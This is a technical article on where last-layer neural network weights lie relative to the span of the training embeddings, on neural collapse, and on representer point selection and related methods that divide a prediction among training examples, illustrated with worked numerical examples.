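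Most networks start from random weights, and part of a random vector lies outside the span. The gradient of the loss has no component there, so only weight decay can change that part. Each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 61 per cent of it remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7 per cent after 100,000. Learning rates usually fall during training, which slows the decay. If η drops to 0.01 after one third of the 100,000 steps and to 0.001 after two thirds, 16 per cent remains at the end.

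Momentum can make weight decay act much faster, depending on how the optimiser applies the decay. Coupled decay adds λw to the gradient before the optimiser processes it, so momentum accumulates the decay along with the rest of the gradient. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, this makes the decay about ten times as fast. Decoupled decay shrinks the weights in a separate step, so momentum doesn't speed it up.

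The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits sum to zero across classes, so the loss never changes the sum of the rows of W, and again only weight decay can. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, tracked the squared length of this sum in a small residual network trained on clothing images. It fell by more than 99.5 per cent under stochastic gradient descent with coupled decay, but only 69 per cent with decoupled decay.

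Dead units are a simple case of the same rule. The gradient with respect to a dead unit's outgoing weights is zero, so those weights keep the values they had when the unit died, unless weight decay shrinks them towards zero.

Yeh and colleagues proved that W lies in the span at any stationary point of a loss with an L2 penalty on W, so the starting point doesn't matter if training reaches one. They add that the optimiser must reach it with high precision. For this, they continue training with a more exact method after stochastic gradient descent has converged, and note that continuing for the last layer alone is enough.

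### What takes them out

Random initialisation is the most obvious reason the weights have a component outside the span. If the training embeddings have rank r, an average of (ℓ − r)/ℓ of a random starting vector's squared length lies outside their span. For a new output layer on top of a frozen ResNet-50 with 500 training images, this share is 76 per cent. Without weight decay, training leaves this component unchanged.

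When all the layers of a network are trained, the embeddings keep moving after each update to w. Suppose the only training example has the embedding (1, 0) early on, and an update sets w to (0.5, 0). Later the hidden layers move the embedding to (1, 1). The span is now the line through (1, 1), and the projection of w onto it is (0.25, 0.25), so half of the squared length of w lies outside the span. Weight decay also shrinks old updates. With the settings above and no momentum, an update shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in 20,000 steps. If the embeddings stop moving long before training ends, most of what remains in w comes from updates made at their final positions.

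Adam can move the last-layer weights out of the span even when the features are frozen. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step, this divides each coordinate of the gradient by its own size, leaving only the sign. If the only training example has the embedding (1, 3) and the gradient is also (1, 3), gradient descent moves w along (1, 3), but Adam's first update is along (1, 1), and a fifth of that update's squared length is outside the span. Adam does not give weight to dead units, though, because a coordinate with zero gradient gets no update.

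If the L2 penalty is part of the gradient that Adam processes, a stationary point is still a point where the penalised gradient vanishes, so the weights return to the span if training converges. AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, decouples the decay and has a different resting point. Once the weights stop drifting, the decay and the scaled gradient must balance in each coordinate:

wⱼ = −(1/λ) × (average gradient)ⱼ / (root mean square gradient)ⱼ

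The average gradient is a weighted sum of training embeddings. Dividing each coordinate by a separate number takes the result out of the span, unless the gradients are equally large in every coordinate.

Zhao and colleagues analyse a simplified optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, so the weights settle at minus the sign vector divided by λ. They fix the features so that each of K classes has a single embedding, with K coordinates that add up to zero. In the limit, each class's row has 1/λ at that class's own coordinate and −1/λ everywhere else. These coordinates don't add up to zero, so a share (1 − 2/K)² of the row's squared length lies outside the span, which is 64 per cent for ten classes. In this idealised case, the out-of-span component is the same for every row and so has no effect on the probabilities, but nothing guarantees this in a real network.

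The penalty itself can put the weights outside the span. Suppose the training embedding (1, 3) must have a logit of 1. The weights with the smallest L2 norm are (0.1, 0.3), which are in the span. An L1 penalty, the sum of absolute values, is smallest at (0, 1/3), because the second feature adds more to the logit per unit of weight. The component outside the span accounts for a tenth of this vector's squared length.

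Tied weights can also lie outside the span. The network uses each tied row both as a token's input embedding and as its last-layer weights, so the row's gradient has a second part, which comes from the texts that contain the token. This part is backpropagated through all the layers and is generally not a weighted sum of last-layer embeddings.

Finally, the reference set may not contain everything the network was trained on. An analyst who has only the fine-tuning examples can't reconstruct weights that come from pretraining. Random crops and flips cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because the updates used the embeddings of the altered images. Dropout and batch normalisation also make the embeddings used in training differ from those the finished network computes for the same inputs.

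When the reference embeddings span all ℓ dimensions, w is always in their span, but these effects still change what the coefficients mean. For a full-rank network trained with AdamW, one can always solve for coefficients that reproduce the weights, but those coefficients have no particular relation to the derivatives rᵢ from training.

### Neural collapse

Long training can shrink the span to a few dimensions. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers on seven data sets, continuing well after almost every training image was classified correctly. They found four changes in the last layer, which together they call neural collapse:

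- **Variability collapse (NC1).** The embeddings of each class converge to their class mean.
- **Equal spacing (NC2).** After subtraction of the overall mean, the class means become equally long, and the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1) for C classes. With three classes they are 120 degrees apart.
- **Alignment (NC3).** The rows of W become proportional to these centred class means.
- **Nearest mean (NC4).** The network chooses the class whose mean is closest to the embedding.

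The first change makes the span small. If ten classes collapse completely, the training embeddings span at most ten dimensions, even if each embedding has 2,048 coordinates. Li and Huang's model leads to the same limit. But the third change puts the weights inside this span, because a centred class mean is a weighted sum of training embeddings. So under full collapse, the weights have no component outside the span, even though the span covers few of the available dimensions.

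This guarantee depends on how the network is trained. Papyan and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, without data augmentation. Zhao and colleagues trained about 3,900 small image networks with different optimisers and found that AdamW does not produce the full pattern. For each optimiser, the table shows the run whose W came closest to the class means, among runs with over 99 per cent training accuracy. Misalignment is the distance between W and the matrix of centred class means after both are scaled to length 1, so 0 means perfect alignment and 1.41 means no correlation. Because the class means are in the span, this distance limits the share of W's squared length that can lie outside the span.

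| Optimiser and decay | Within-class spread | Misalignment | Largest possible out-of-span share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, coupled | 0.02 | 0.13 | 2% |
| Gradient descent, decoupled | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1% |
| Adam, coupled | 0.04 | 0.17 | 3% |
| AdamW, decoupled | 0.01 | 0.49 | 23% |

The AdamW network's embeddings collapsed as tightly as any, so their span was small, but its weights did not align with the class means. In a run with settings like those of Papyan and colleagues, AdamW's misalignment was 0.78, so the out-of-span share could be as high as 52 per cent. The share may be much lower, because weights can differ from the class means and still lie in the span.

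Zhao and colleagues also mixed coupled and decoupled weight decay while holding the total fixed. As they shifted the mix from decoupled to coupled, the misalignment shrank smoothly and validation accuracy hardly changed. An engineer who wants to explain the weights in terms of training examples could therefore choose coupled decay with little loss of accuracy, at least in small networks. The team's first results for vision transformers suggest the same.

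Many networks never train long enough for their embeddings to collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of variability collapse within the usual number of training steps for a ResNet-50 on two image data sets and a BERT model on two text data sets. Even when the training embeddings collapse, the test embeddings may not. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) showed this for a residual network on CIFAR-10, whose test embeddings stayed spread out. Such test embeddings can lie outside the span of the collapsed training embeddings, and then any component of the weights outside that span affects their logits.

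Language models are further from collapse. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) treated the next token as the class and measured the variance of hidden states in 14 GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. Variance between positions with the same next token made up 79 to 91 per cent of the total in 13 of the models and 69 per cent in GPT-2 XL, whereas under full collapse it would be zero. This share showed no consistent trend between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, which suggests that models do not approach collapse as they get larger. The hidden states came from one layer before the last, so the figures for the embeddings themselves may differ.

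There is a good reason for the spread. Suppose a model must choose between "is" and "are". If all embeddings that precede either word were the same point, the linear last layer would give the same odds in every context. Abrahao proves a lower bound for such a pair of tokens:

D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

Here D is the variance of the embeddings, q is the average probability of the first token given that one of the two comes next, and I is the information that the context provides about which one it is. R is an upper limit on the distance between the two tokens' rows in W. If the tokens are equally common and R = 1, the variance must be at least four times the information (in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms). In a test on 286 pairs of tokens, the variance along the difference between the two rows always exceeded the corresponding version of the bound, typically by a factor of 21. The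 bound rules out complete collapse but explains only a small part of the variance.

### Measuring the out-of-span share

With access to the weights and a reference set, one can measure the out-of-span component directly.

1. Compute the embeddings of the reference examples exactly as W receives them, after any final normalisation, and stack them as the rows of Φ. Add a column of ones to treat b as a weight. Do not subtract the mean embedding, because the weights may use that direction.
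2. Compute the singular value decomposition Φ = USVᵀ in double precision. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the embedding space, and S holds their singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …
3. Choose a cutoff τ, and let Vᵣ contain the columns of V whose singular values exceed τs₁.
4. Compute v = w − VᵣVᵣᵀw for each row of W. This is the out-of-span component.
5. Report ‖v‖²/‖w‖² for the weights, and compare v·φ(x) with the whole logit for a set of test inputs.
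6. Subtract v from the weights. The training logits should barely change, and the number of test predictions that do change shows how much the component matters.

For a classifier, one should also apply steps 4 and 5 to the differences between weight rows, since only these affect the probabilities. With millions of embeddings, a QR decomposition can first reduce Φ to an ℓ by ℓ triangular matrix with the same singular values. Lanzillotta and Hofmann do this for their matrices because forming a product such as ΦᵀΦ squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values, which can make the small ones impossible to distinguish from rounding error.

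The out-of-span share depends on τ, the cutoff relative to the largest singular value. In the three-dimensional example with the additional embedding (1, 1, 0.001), the singular values are 2.14, 0.66 and 0.0007, so the smallest is 0.00033 times the largest. With τ = 0.0001, all three directions count and the out-of-span share is zero. With τ = 0.001, the third direction no longer counts, the share rises to 64 per cent, and about 1.5 of the test logit of 2.5 is unexplained. Neither answer is wrong, but the first cutoff allows coefficients in the thousands, and the second treats a barely used direction as unused.

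It helps to derive the cutoff from the size of the change in the training logits that an analyst is willing to ignore. A weight component of size c along a direction with singular value s changes the training logits by a root mean square of cs/√n. In the example this is 0.0012, so removing the component would barely change the training logits, even though it supplies more than half of the test logit.

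Rounding error limits how low the cutoff can be. Many language models run in bfloat16, which rounds each number by up to 0.4 per cent. The rounding errors point in all directions, so embeddings that lie in a small subspace will appear to fill the whole space if the cutoff is very low. Converting the stored embeddings to double precision doesn't remove these errors.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann used a singular-value cutoff of 10⁻⁹ in double precision and repeated their counts at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². For the hidden layers of their ReLU networks, lowering the cutoff from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² changed the share of free directions by less than one percentage point. Networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU common in transformers, had no clear gap between small and negligible singular values late in training. For such networks, a single out-of-span share would depend on an arbitrary cutoff, so a plot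 of the share against the cutoff is more informative.

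## How can a prediction be divided among the training examples?

If the last-layer weights lie in the span of the training embeddings, we can divide every logit exactly among the training examples. This requires a coefficient for each example, and when there are more examples than embedding dimensions, infinitely many sets of coefficients give the same weights. Representer point selection, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes its coefficients from the training loss.

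### From a zero gradient to a sum over examples

Suppose training minimises the average loss plus an L2 penalty on W:

J = (1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ‖W‖²

As before, w is the row of W for one class, and rᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to that class's logit. The derivation has four steps:

1. The penalty adds 2λw to the gradient of the average loss, so the gradient of J with respect to w is (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢφ(xᵢ) + 2λw.
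2. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so 2λw = −(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢφ(xᵢ).
3. Dividing by 2λ gives w = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ), with αᵢ = −rᵢ/(2λn).
4. The dot product with the embedding of a test input x gives w·φ(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x).

Each term αᵢK(xᵢ, x) is the representer value of example i. Yeh and colleagues leave out the constant b. If b has no penalty, it remains as an extra term that isn't attributed to any example. Their proof requires a positive λ. It uses only the gradient with respect to W, so it doesn't need a convex loss, a minimum, or converged hidden layers.

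For a softmax with cross-entropy loss, the derivative rᵢ is pᵢ − tᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives the class on example i, and tᵢ is 1 if the example carries that class's label and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is then

αᵢ = (tᵢ − pᵢ)/(2λn)

Examples of the class have positive coefficients and all others have negative ones. An example has a large representer value if the network fits it poorly and its embedding has a large dot product with the test embedding.

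Yeh and colleagues call examples with positive representer values excitatory, because they raise the logit, and those with negative values inhibitory. In a residual network, the pooled features come from ReLU units and are never negative, so K is never negative either, and the coefficient alone determines the sign. Every training image of a horse is then excitatory for the horse logit, and every other image is inhibitory. After a LayerNorm, dot products can be negative, so an example can be inhibitory for its own class.

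### A two-example case

Suppose a network is trained on two images and has one output, the horse logit, which a sigmoid turns into a probability. With λ = 0.057 and b = 0, the stationary point is w = (1.10, −1.10). The test image has the embedding (3, 1).

| | Horse image | Car image |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Logit | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| Probability of "horse" | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Loss derivative rᵢ | −0.25 | 0.25 |
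| Coefficient αᵢ = −rᵢ/(4λ) | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| Kernel value with the test image | 7 | 5 |
| Representer value | 7.7 | −5.5 |

The two representer values add up to 2.2, which is the test logit w·φ(x) and gives a probability of 0.90. Each is larger than the logit in absolute value, so a reader who saw only the excitatory image would miss a large negative contribution.

If we keep the embeddings fixed and fit the weights again on the horse image alone, the logit is 3.8, not the 7.7 we get by just subtracting the car image's contribution. The horse image's coefficient falls from 1.10 to 0.54 because its contribution no longer has to offset the car image's.

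### Training with the penalty and refitting a finished model

An engineer who controls the training can include the penalty from the start. Yeh and colleagues point out that weight decay is already common and argue that it does not reduce accuracy. The only extra step is a more exact final stage of training, which brings the last layer to a stationary point.

For a network that somebody else has trained, perhaps without a penalty, they freeze φ and refit W so that the outputs match the original ones. The loss is the cross-entropy between the original probabilities qᵢ and the refitted probabilities pᵢ, plus the same L2 penalty. This problem is convex in W, and the coefficients become

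αᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ)/(2λn)

The refit doesn't use the labels. Its coefficients measure how far the penalty has pulled the refitted model away from the original on each example. A smaller λ keeps the two models closer but slows the optimisation. Since the refitted weights lie in the span of the training features, the refit also drops any component of the original weights outside it, along with that component's effect on test inputs.

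Yeh and colleagues also give a suitable loss for ReLU outputs, which lets the same procedure divide a hidden unit's activation among the training examples.

### What the 2018 experiments found

Yeh and colleagues tested the refit on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, with λ = 0.001. The correlation between the original probabilities and those computed from the representer sum was almost 1 on both training and test images. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, however, so the high correlation mainly shows that the two models chose the same classes with high confidence. It is weaker evidence that they agree on images where the network was unsure.

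**Repairing labels.** To simulate cleaning a data set, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40 per cent of the labels on CIFAR-10 images of automobiles and horses. A logistic regression trained to tell the two classes apart with these labels had a test accuracy of only 0.55. A simulated user then checked the training images in order of |αᵢ|, corrected the wrong labels and retrained the model. Checking in this order uncovered as many wrong labels as using influence functions, which estimate how slightly changing an example's training weight would affect the loss on a test input. It also led to higher test accuracy, and both methods did better than checking in random order.

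This is good evidence that the coefficients help with cleaning data, but it doesn't test the kernel. For an example's own label, |αᵢ| is (1 − pᵢ)/(2λn) and the loss is −log pᵢ. Both fall as pᵢ rises, so sorting by |αᵢ| gives the same order as sorting by the same model's training loss.

Yeh and colleagues examined why a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on photographs of animals misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory for all 12. They showed antelopes with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, but were labeled only as the other animal. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the network learned from these labels to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear beside something large. They suggest removing such images or allowing several labels per image.

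The finding is useful to anyone maintaining the data set, but it does not fully explain the 12 errors. The four images might lower the antelope logit just as much for the 166 antelopes that the network recognised. They also help explain only why the antelope logit was low, not why the deer logit was higher. Explaining that would require dividing the difference between the two logits among the training examples, using each example's deer coefficient minus its antelope coefficient.

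For a photograph of a rhino, the inhibitory examples included elephants and zebras, while influence functions returned nothing useful. In a preliminary test on film reviews, the most inhibitory example for a negative review was a positive review that used negative words to describe a character. Yeh and colleagues also differentiated the representer sum with respect to the pixels. This splits a map of the pixels that most affect a logit into one map per training image. For a test image of a zebra, the training image with the clearest face gave the map most concentrated on the test animal's face.

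Reviewers of the paper by Yeh and colleagues liked the debugging results more than the explanations. One objected that the method doesn't show which part of an inhibitory image matters, so the viewer comes up with the explanation. Another proposed removing the examples with the largest representer values, retraining, and seeing when the prediction changes.

**Computing time.** The table gives the average time for scoring all training images against one test image.

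| Data set | Influence functions, per test image | Refit, once | Representer values, per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 267 s | 7.1 s | 0.10 s |
| Animals with Attributes | 173 s | 12.4 s | 0.19 s |

Representer values are faster to compute because each takes one dot product once the embeddings and coefficients are in memory. But influence functions have become faster since 2018, and *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists several approximations that need less computation, so the ratios in the table no longer reflect the current options.

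### Unstable and repetitive rankings

The refit leaves the choice of λ to the user. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, showed that this choice can change the explanation. They refitted a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with λ set to 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1, and listed the top three training images for one test image each time. The list for the smallest λ shared no images with any of the other three. It is therefore unclear whether such a list explains the original network or the refitted one.

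The order can reverse, as in this example of a model with a sigmoid output, trained with the penalty. Two training images of horses have embeddings (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the test embedding is (1, 2), so the kernel values are 3 and 2.

| Penalty λ | Coefficients | Representer values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0118 and 0.0124 | 0.036 and 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.446 and 2.29 | 1.34 and 4.59 |

The strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, so both images have probabilities near 0.5 and similar coefficients. The kernel therefore determines their order. Under the weak penalty, the model easily fits the image with the longer embedding. That image's coefficient is only a fifth of the other's, so it ranks lower despite its higher similarity.

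Sui and colleagues also found that test images with the same predicted class often get the same explanation. Four such images had the same top three training images, in the same order. In a two-class version of the task, a training image's rank correlated strongly with αᵢφ(xᵢ), the part of its representer value that doesn't depend on the test image.

This is likely because neural collapse brings embeddings of the same class close together, so their kernel values with any given training image are similar, while the coefficients can differ greatly between training images. If a model trained with the penalty gives one training image's label a probability of 0.999 and another's 0.6, the second image's coefficient is 400 times the first's. The first image can then rank higher only if its kernel value is more than 400 times the second's.

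A decomposition can list the same training examples for many test images without being wrong. The last layer applies the same weights to every input, so any decomposition of those weights by a fixed kernel will treat two test images alike if their embeddings are nearly the same. The list then describes how the network recognises the class, but does little to explain why it misclassified a particular image.

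### A local expansion around the trained weights

Sui and colleagues avoid the penalty by expanding the gradient around a point close to the trained weights. For a single logit, let w be the trained weights and w′ a nearby vector, which they obtain by taking one step from w that increases the loss. Let g be the gradient of the average loss and H the matrix of its second derivatives at w′. If training has converged, g(w) is close to zero, and a first-order expansion gives

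0 ≈ g(w′) + H(w − w′)

Solving for w and writing the gradient as a sum over examples gives

w ≈ w′ − (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢH⁻¹φ(xᵢ)

where the rᵢ are the loss derivatives at w′. The logit of a test input is therefore

w·φ(x) ≈ w′·φ(x) − (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x)

The left side is the logit of the original network, so the method explains that network and not a refitted one. But the term w′·φ(x) doesn't belong to any training example. Sui and colleagues divide it equally, giving each of the n examples w′·φ(x)/n, so it cannot affect their ranking.

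The equal shares also make up most of the logit, because w′ is only a small step from w. Take a model with one feature, two training examples with feature values 1 and 2, a target of 1 for both, and a loss of half the squared error. The best weight is 0.6 and H is 2.5. If w′ = w, a test input with feature value 1 has an output of 0.6, which splits as follows:

| | First example | Second example |
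|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Individual term | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.22 |

The individual terms, which determine the ranking, add up to zero. Each term estimates how much the output would change if its example counted twice in training, as does an influence function for the output. Sui and colleagues note that the two formulas are similar, and their examples support this. For three test images, they list the four most positive and four most negative training images under each method, and 22 of the 24 images are the same.

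Their formula has the form of a coefficient times K(xᵢ, x), but this is only notation. An equal share can also be written this way, with the coefficient w′·φ(x)/(nK(xᵢ, x)), which depends on the test input. The similarity that affects the ranking is φ(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x). When H has an inverse, rescaling the features doesn't change this similarity, an advantage over K that it shares with φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z). When H has no inverse, one has to add a small constant to its diagonal. The similarity then depends on scale again, and there is again a setting to choose.

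In their own checks, the new rankings differed between test images of the same class and hardly changed when they varied the size of the step from w to w′ by a factor of 20. They also repeated the label-repair test with 20 to 30 per cent of labels flipped. After the simulated user had checked 40 per cent of the training data, the new method was up to 3 per cent better than representer point selection on CIFAR-10, which meant it had found about 60 more wrong labels. On film reviews it was about 1 per cent better, or about 35 more wrong labels found.

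These gains are small, and they are in finding wrong labels. The evidence that the new explanations suit individual predictions better consists of examples. In one, the top three explanations for a film review that began with "This" also began with "This", which might reflect a pattern the network had learned or be a coincidence.

### Tests and uses since then

In independent tests, representer point selection has been better at finding suspicious labels than at predicting the effect of retraining. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, compared it with other attribution methods. In one test, they trained many models on random halves of the data and checked whether the summed scores of the examples in each half predicted that model's output. Representer values did better than chance for logistic regression on handwritten digits, but only about as well as random scores for neural networks.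 Only TRAK, which compares gradients of all the parameters and averages over several models, worked on the larger networks.

Representer point selection was better than chance at finding flipped labels on logistic regression and a small fully connected network. On a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, only TRAK was better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests on networks with random, untrained weights. Representer point selection performed close to chance, while TRAK, influence functions and a method based on gradients at training checkpoints gave some information. Representer point selection's poor performance is unsurprising, because its theorem requires a stationary point and random weights are far from one.

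Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *On Support Samples of Next Word Prediction*, used the coefficients to study a language model's training data as a whole. They trained a model with the GPT-2 architecture on 2.37 million next-token examples. They dropped the constant factor, so an example's coefficient for a token is 1 − p if that token comes next and −p otherwise. They called an example a support sample if its coefficient for any token was at least 0.9 in absolute value. Support samples made up 54 per cent of all examples, 86 per cent of examples where the next word was a verb, and 20 per cent of examples where it was punctuation.

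Support samples are roughly the examples that the model predicts badly, and they often contain rare patterns. For the token "etts", examples from names that occurred once in the data, such as "Burnetts", were support samples, while examples from "Plunketts", which occurred 68 times, were not.

Li and colleagues also subtracted the contributions of individual support samples from the trained weights. The token "hens" had ten support samples, half excitatory and half inhibitory. Subtracting the excitatory samples raised the loss from 0.24 to 16.73 at positions where "hens" came next. Subtracting the inhibitory samples lowered that loss to zero but raised the average loss over all examples from 3.28 to 4.75, so the inhibitory samples were keeping the model from predicting "hens" in the wrong places.

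Retraining gave different results. The table shows the test loss after training on subsets of the data. The sampled subsets favour examples with large coefficients, and the random subsets are as large as the set of support samples.

| Training data | Only the output layer retrained | Whole model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 5.08 | 5.08 |
| Support samples only | 5.64 | 6.57 |
| Sampled by coefficient | 5.13 | 5.69 |
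| Random | 5.18 | 5.47 |

Sampling examples by coefficient worked slightly better than random sampling when φ was fixed, but worse when the hidden layers also had to learn. The size of an example's coefficient in W is therefore a poor guide to whether the model needs that example in order to learn good features, and a method that treats φ as given can't detect this.

*PARIS* (Camporeale, 2025) uses representer values to choose which training examples to delete for a model that forecasts geomagnetic storms. The method repeatedly finds the validation example with the largest error and deletes the training example whose share, if removed from the sum, would reduce that error most. It retrains the network after each batch of deletions. With 74 per cent of the data removed on average, the root-mean-square error was 30.3, compared with 30.8 for ordinary training and 29.7 for a method that gives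 rare values more weight. On the most extreme 1 per cent of values, the error was 75 for *PARIS*, 113 for ordinary training and 97 for the weighting method.

The gain on extreme storms is large, but it is weak evidence for the theory behind the method. Camporeale describes the change in error from deleting an example as exact, but refitting also changes the coefficients of the remaining examples, as with the horse and the car. The paper also defines the coefficients in two incompatible ways. One formula solves the penalised least-squares problem, while the algorithm's listing uses the model's predictions on the training examples, which produces shares that don't add up to the output.

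More recent work treats representer point selection mainly as a fast way to score data. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) includes it in a survey of data-selection methods and notes that it is efficient because it needs only last-layer features. Explanations also require choosing which of the scored examples to show. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) measured how useful small sets of training documents are for explaining a model's output, and found that common ways of choosing them often do worse than picking at random. They propose balancing a document's influence against how representative it is, instead of simply showing the highest-scoring ones.

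## What can an explanation do when the weights lie outside the span?

Representer values add up to a logit only if the weights lie in the span of the training embeddings. In the three-dimensional example, where w = (2, −1, 3) and the test embedding is (1, 1, 0.5), the two training examples contribute 3 and −2 to a logit of 2.5, and the remaining 1.5 comes from neither. An analyst can accept this remainder and explain the closest model whose weights lie in the span, trace the weights back through training to find where the remainder came from, or describe the test embedding, instead of the weights, in terms of other examples.

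### Axioms for dividing a prediction

Tsai and colleagues explain the closest model inside the span. They start from six axioms about the share that each training example gets in an output:

- **Efficiency:** the shares of all training examples add up to the output.
- **Self-explanation:** an example with no share in its own output has no share in any other output.
- **Symmetric zero:** if one example has no share in another's output, the reverse also holds, provided both have a share in their own.
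- **Symmetric cycle:** go around any loop of training examples and multiply each one's share in the output of the next. The product is the same in both directions.
- **Continuity:** a tiny change in the test input changes the shares only slightly.
- **Irreducibility:** for any group of training examples, the table of their shares in one another's outputs has a determinant of at least zero.

They prove that a division satisfies the last five axioms exactly when every share has the form αᵢK(xᵢ, x). The coefficient αᵢ doesn't depend on the test input, and K is a continuous positive-definite kernel, so it equals a dot product of its two inputs' feature vectors.

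If shares have this form, the share of example i in the output for j, divided by the share of j in the output for i, equals αᵢ/αⱼ. The cycle axiom makes these ratios consistent around every loop, so one can calculate all the coefficients relative to a single reference example. Dividing the shares by the coefficients then leaves a symmetric table of similarities.

The irreducibility axiom is too strong as written. When applied to a single training example, it rules out a negative share in that example's own output. But in the three-dimensional example, the second training example has coefficient −1 and a kernel value of 2 with itself, so its share in its own logit is −2. Representer point selection, which Tsai and colleagues count among their generalized representers, often produces such shares. The theorem needs the determinant condition to apply to the similarities, with the coefficients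 divided out.

The axioms restrict only the form of the shares. None of them involves how training produced the model or what the model would do without a given example.

### The closest model inside the span

Once the user has chosen a kernel, Tsai and colleagues find the coefficients by regression. They fit a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network, of the form g(x) = Σⱼ αⱼK(xⱼ, x). It minimises

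(1/n) Σᵢ L(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)) + (λ/2) αᵀGα

where L is a loss, G is the Gram matrix, and the network's own outputs f(xᵢ) serve as the targets. With the last-layer kernel, αᵀGα is the squared norm of the surrogate's weights, so this is the refitting step of representer point selection. The method also works with any other kernel.

The shares add up to g(x), and they add up to f(x) only if f is a weighted sum of the functions K(xᵢ, ·). In the three-dimensional example, f is not such a sum, so no coefficients can reproduce the 1.5. The table shows the result of the regression, which uses half the squared error as the loss.

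| Penalty λ | First example's share | Second example's share | Sum | Left out of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.07 | −0.98 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.68 |

With a penalty close to zero, the surrogate reproduces both training logits, 2 and 1, but misses 60 per cent of the test logit. Agreement on the training data therefore doesn't show that the surrogate explains a new prediction. A larger penalty adds a second error because it pulls the surrogate away from the network on the training examples too. At λ = 0.1, the two errors partly cancel, so the sum is slightly closer to 2.5 even though the surrogate fits the training data less well. At λ = 1, the second example changes from lowering the logit to raising it.

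### When several sets of coefficients fit

Even when the weights lie inside the span, there may be more than one way to divide them among the training examples. Suppose two training examples both have the one-dimensional embedding 1, and w = 2. Their coefficients can be any two numbers that add up to 2, such as (1, 1) or (5, −3). A test input with embedding 3 has a logit of 6, and the two examples contribute 3 and 3 under the first choice or 15 and −9 under the second.

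Both rows of the Gram matrix in this case are (1, 1), so it has no inverse and maps the vector (1, −1) to zero. Tsai and colleagues prove that adding any vector that the matrix maps to zero to the coefficients leaves the surrogate's output unchanged for every input. With a million images and 2,048 coordinates, the Gram matrix has rank at most 2,048, so the coefficients can vary in at least 997,952 directions without affecting the model.

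To get a single answer, Tsai and colleagues set each coefficient to −1/(nλ) times the derivative of the loss with respect to the surrogate's output on that example. Whether this settles the matter depends on which loss one differentiates. Suppose the one-dimensional model came from minimising half the average squared error plus (λ/2)w², with λ = 0.1. The derivative of this training loss gives αᵢ = (yᵢ − 2)/0.2, where yᵢ is the label. Two different sets of labels lead to the same weight, w = 2:

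| Labels | Coefficients | Weight after refitting without the first example |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 and 2.2 | 1 and 1 | 2.00 |
| 3 and 1.4 | 5 and −3 | 1.27 |

The signs of the training-loss coefficients, 5 and −3, match the effect of removing each example here. With labels 3 and 1.4, removing the first example lowers the weight and removing the second raises it to 2.73. But the regression on the network's outputs doesn't use the labels. Both examples have the output 2, so with λ = 0.1 each gets a coefficient of 0.91, whatever its label. The derivative makes the coefficients unique only after the analyst has chosen the targets, the loss and the penalty.

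Tsai and colleagues also suggest skipping the regression and using the derivative of the original training loss at the network's own outputs. For labels 3 and 1.4, this gives 1 and −0.6. These values have the same signs and proportions as (5, −3), but they add up to a weight of 0.4 instead of 2. Dividing by nλ restores the scale if training used a known L2 penalty and reached a stationary point. Otherwise, the values can rank examples but don't split the logit into contributions from each one.

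### Penalties other than L2

Other penalties, such as L1, can put the weights outside the span even when training converges perfectly. *When is there a representer theorem?* (2008) concludes that L2 is the only p-norm that guarantees a solution in the span. The later proof by Dinuzzo and Schölkopf also covers penalties with corners, such as L1.

Tsai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, keep the loss derivatives as coefficients and change the kernel to suit the penalty. For the L1 penalty λΣⱼ|wⱼ|, every nonzero weight at the minimum satisfies

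(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢφⱼ(xᵢ) + λ sign(wⱼ) = 0

where rᵢ is again the loss derivative for example i. Multiplying by |wⱼ| and rearranging gives

wⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢ|wⱼ|φⱼ(xᵢ), with αᵢ = −rᵢ/(nλ)

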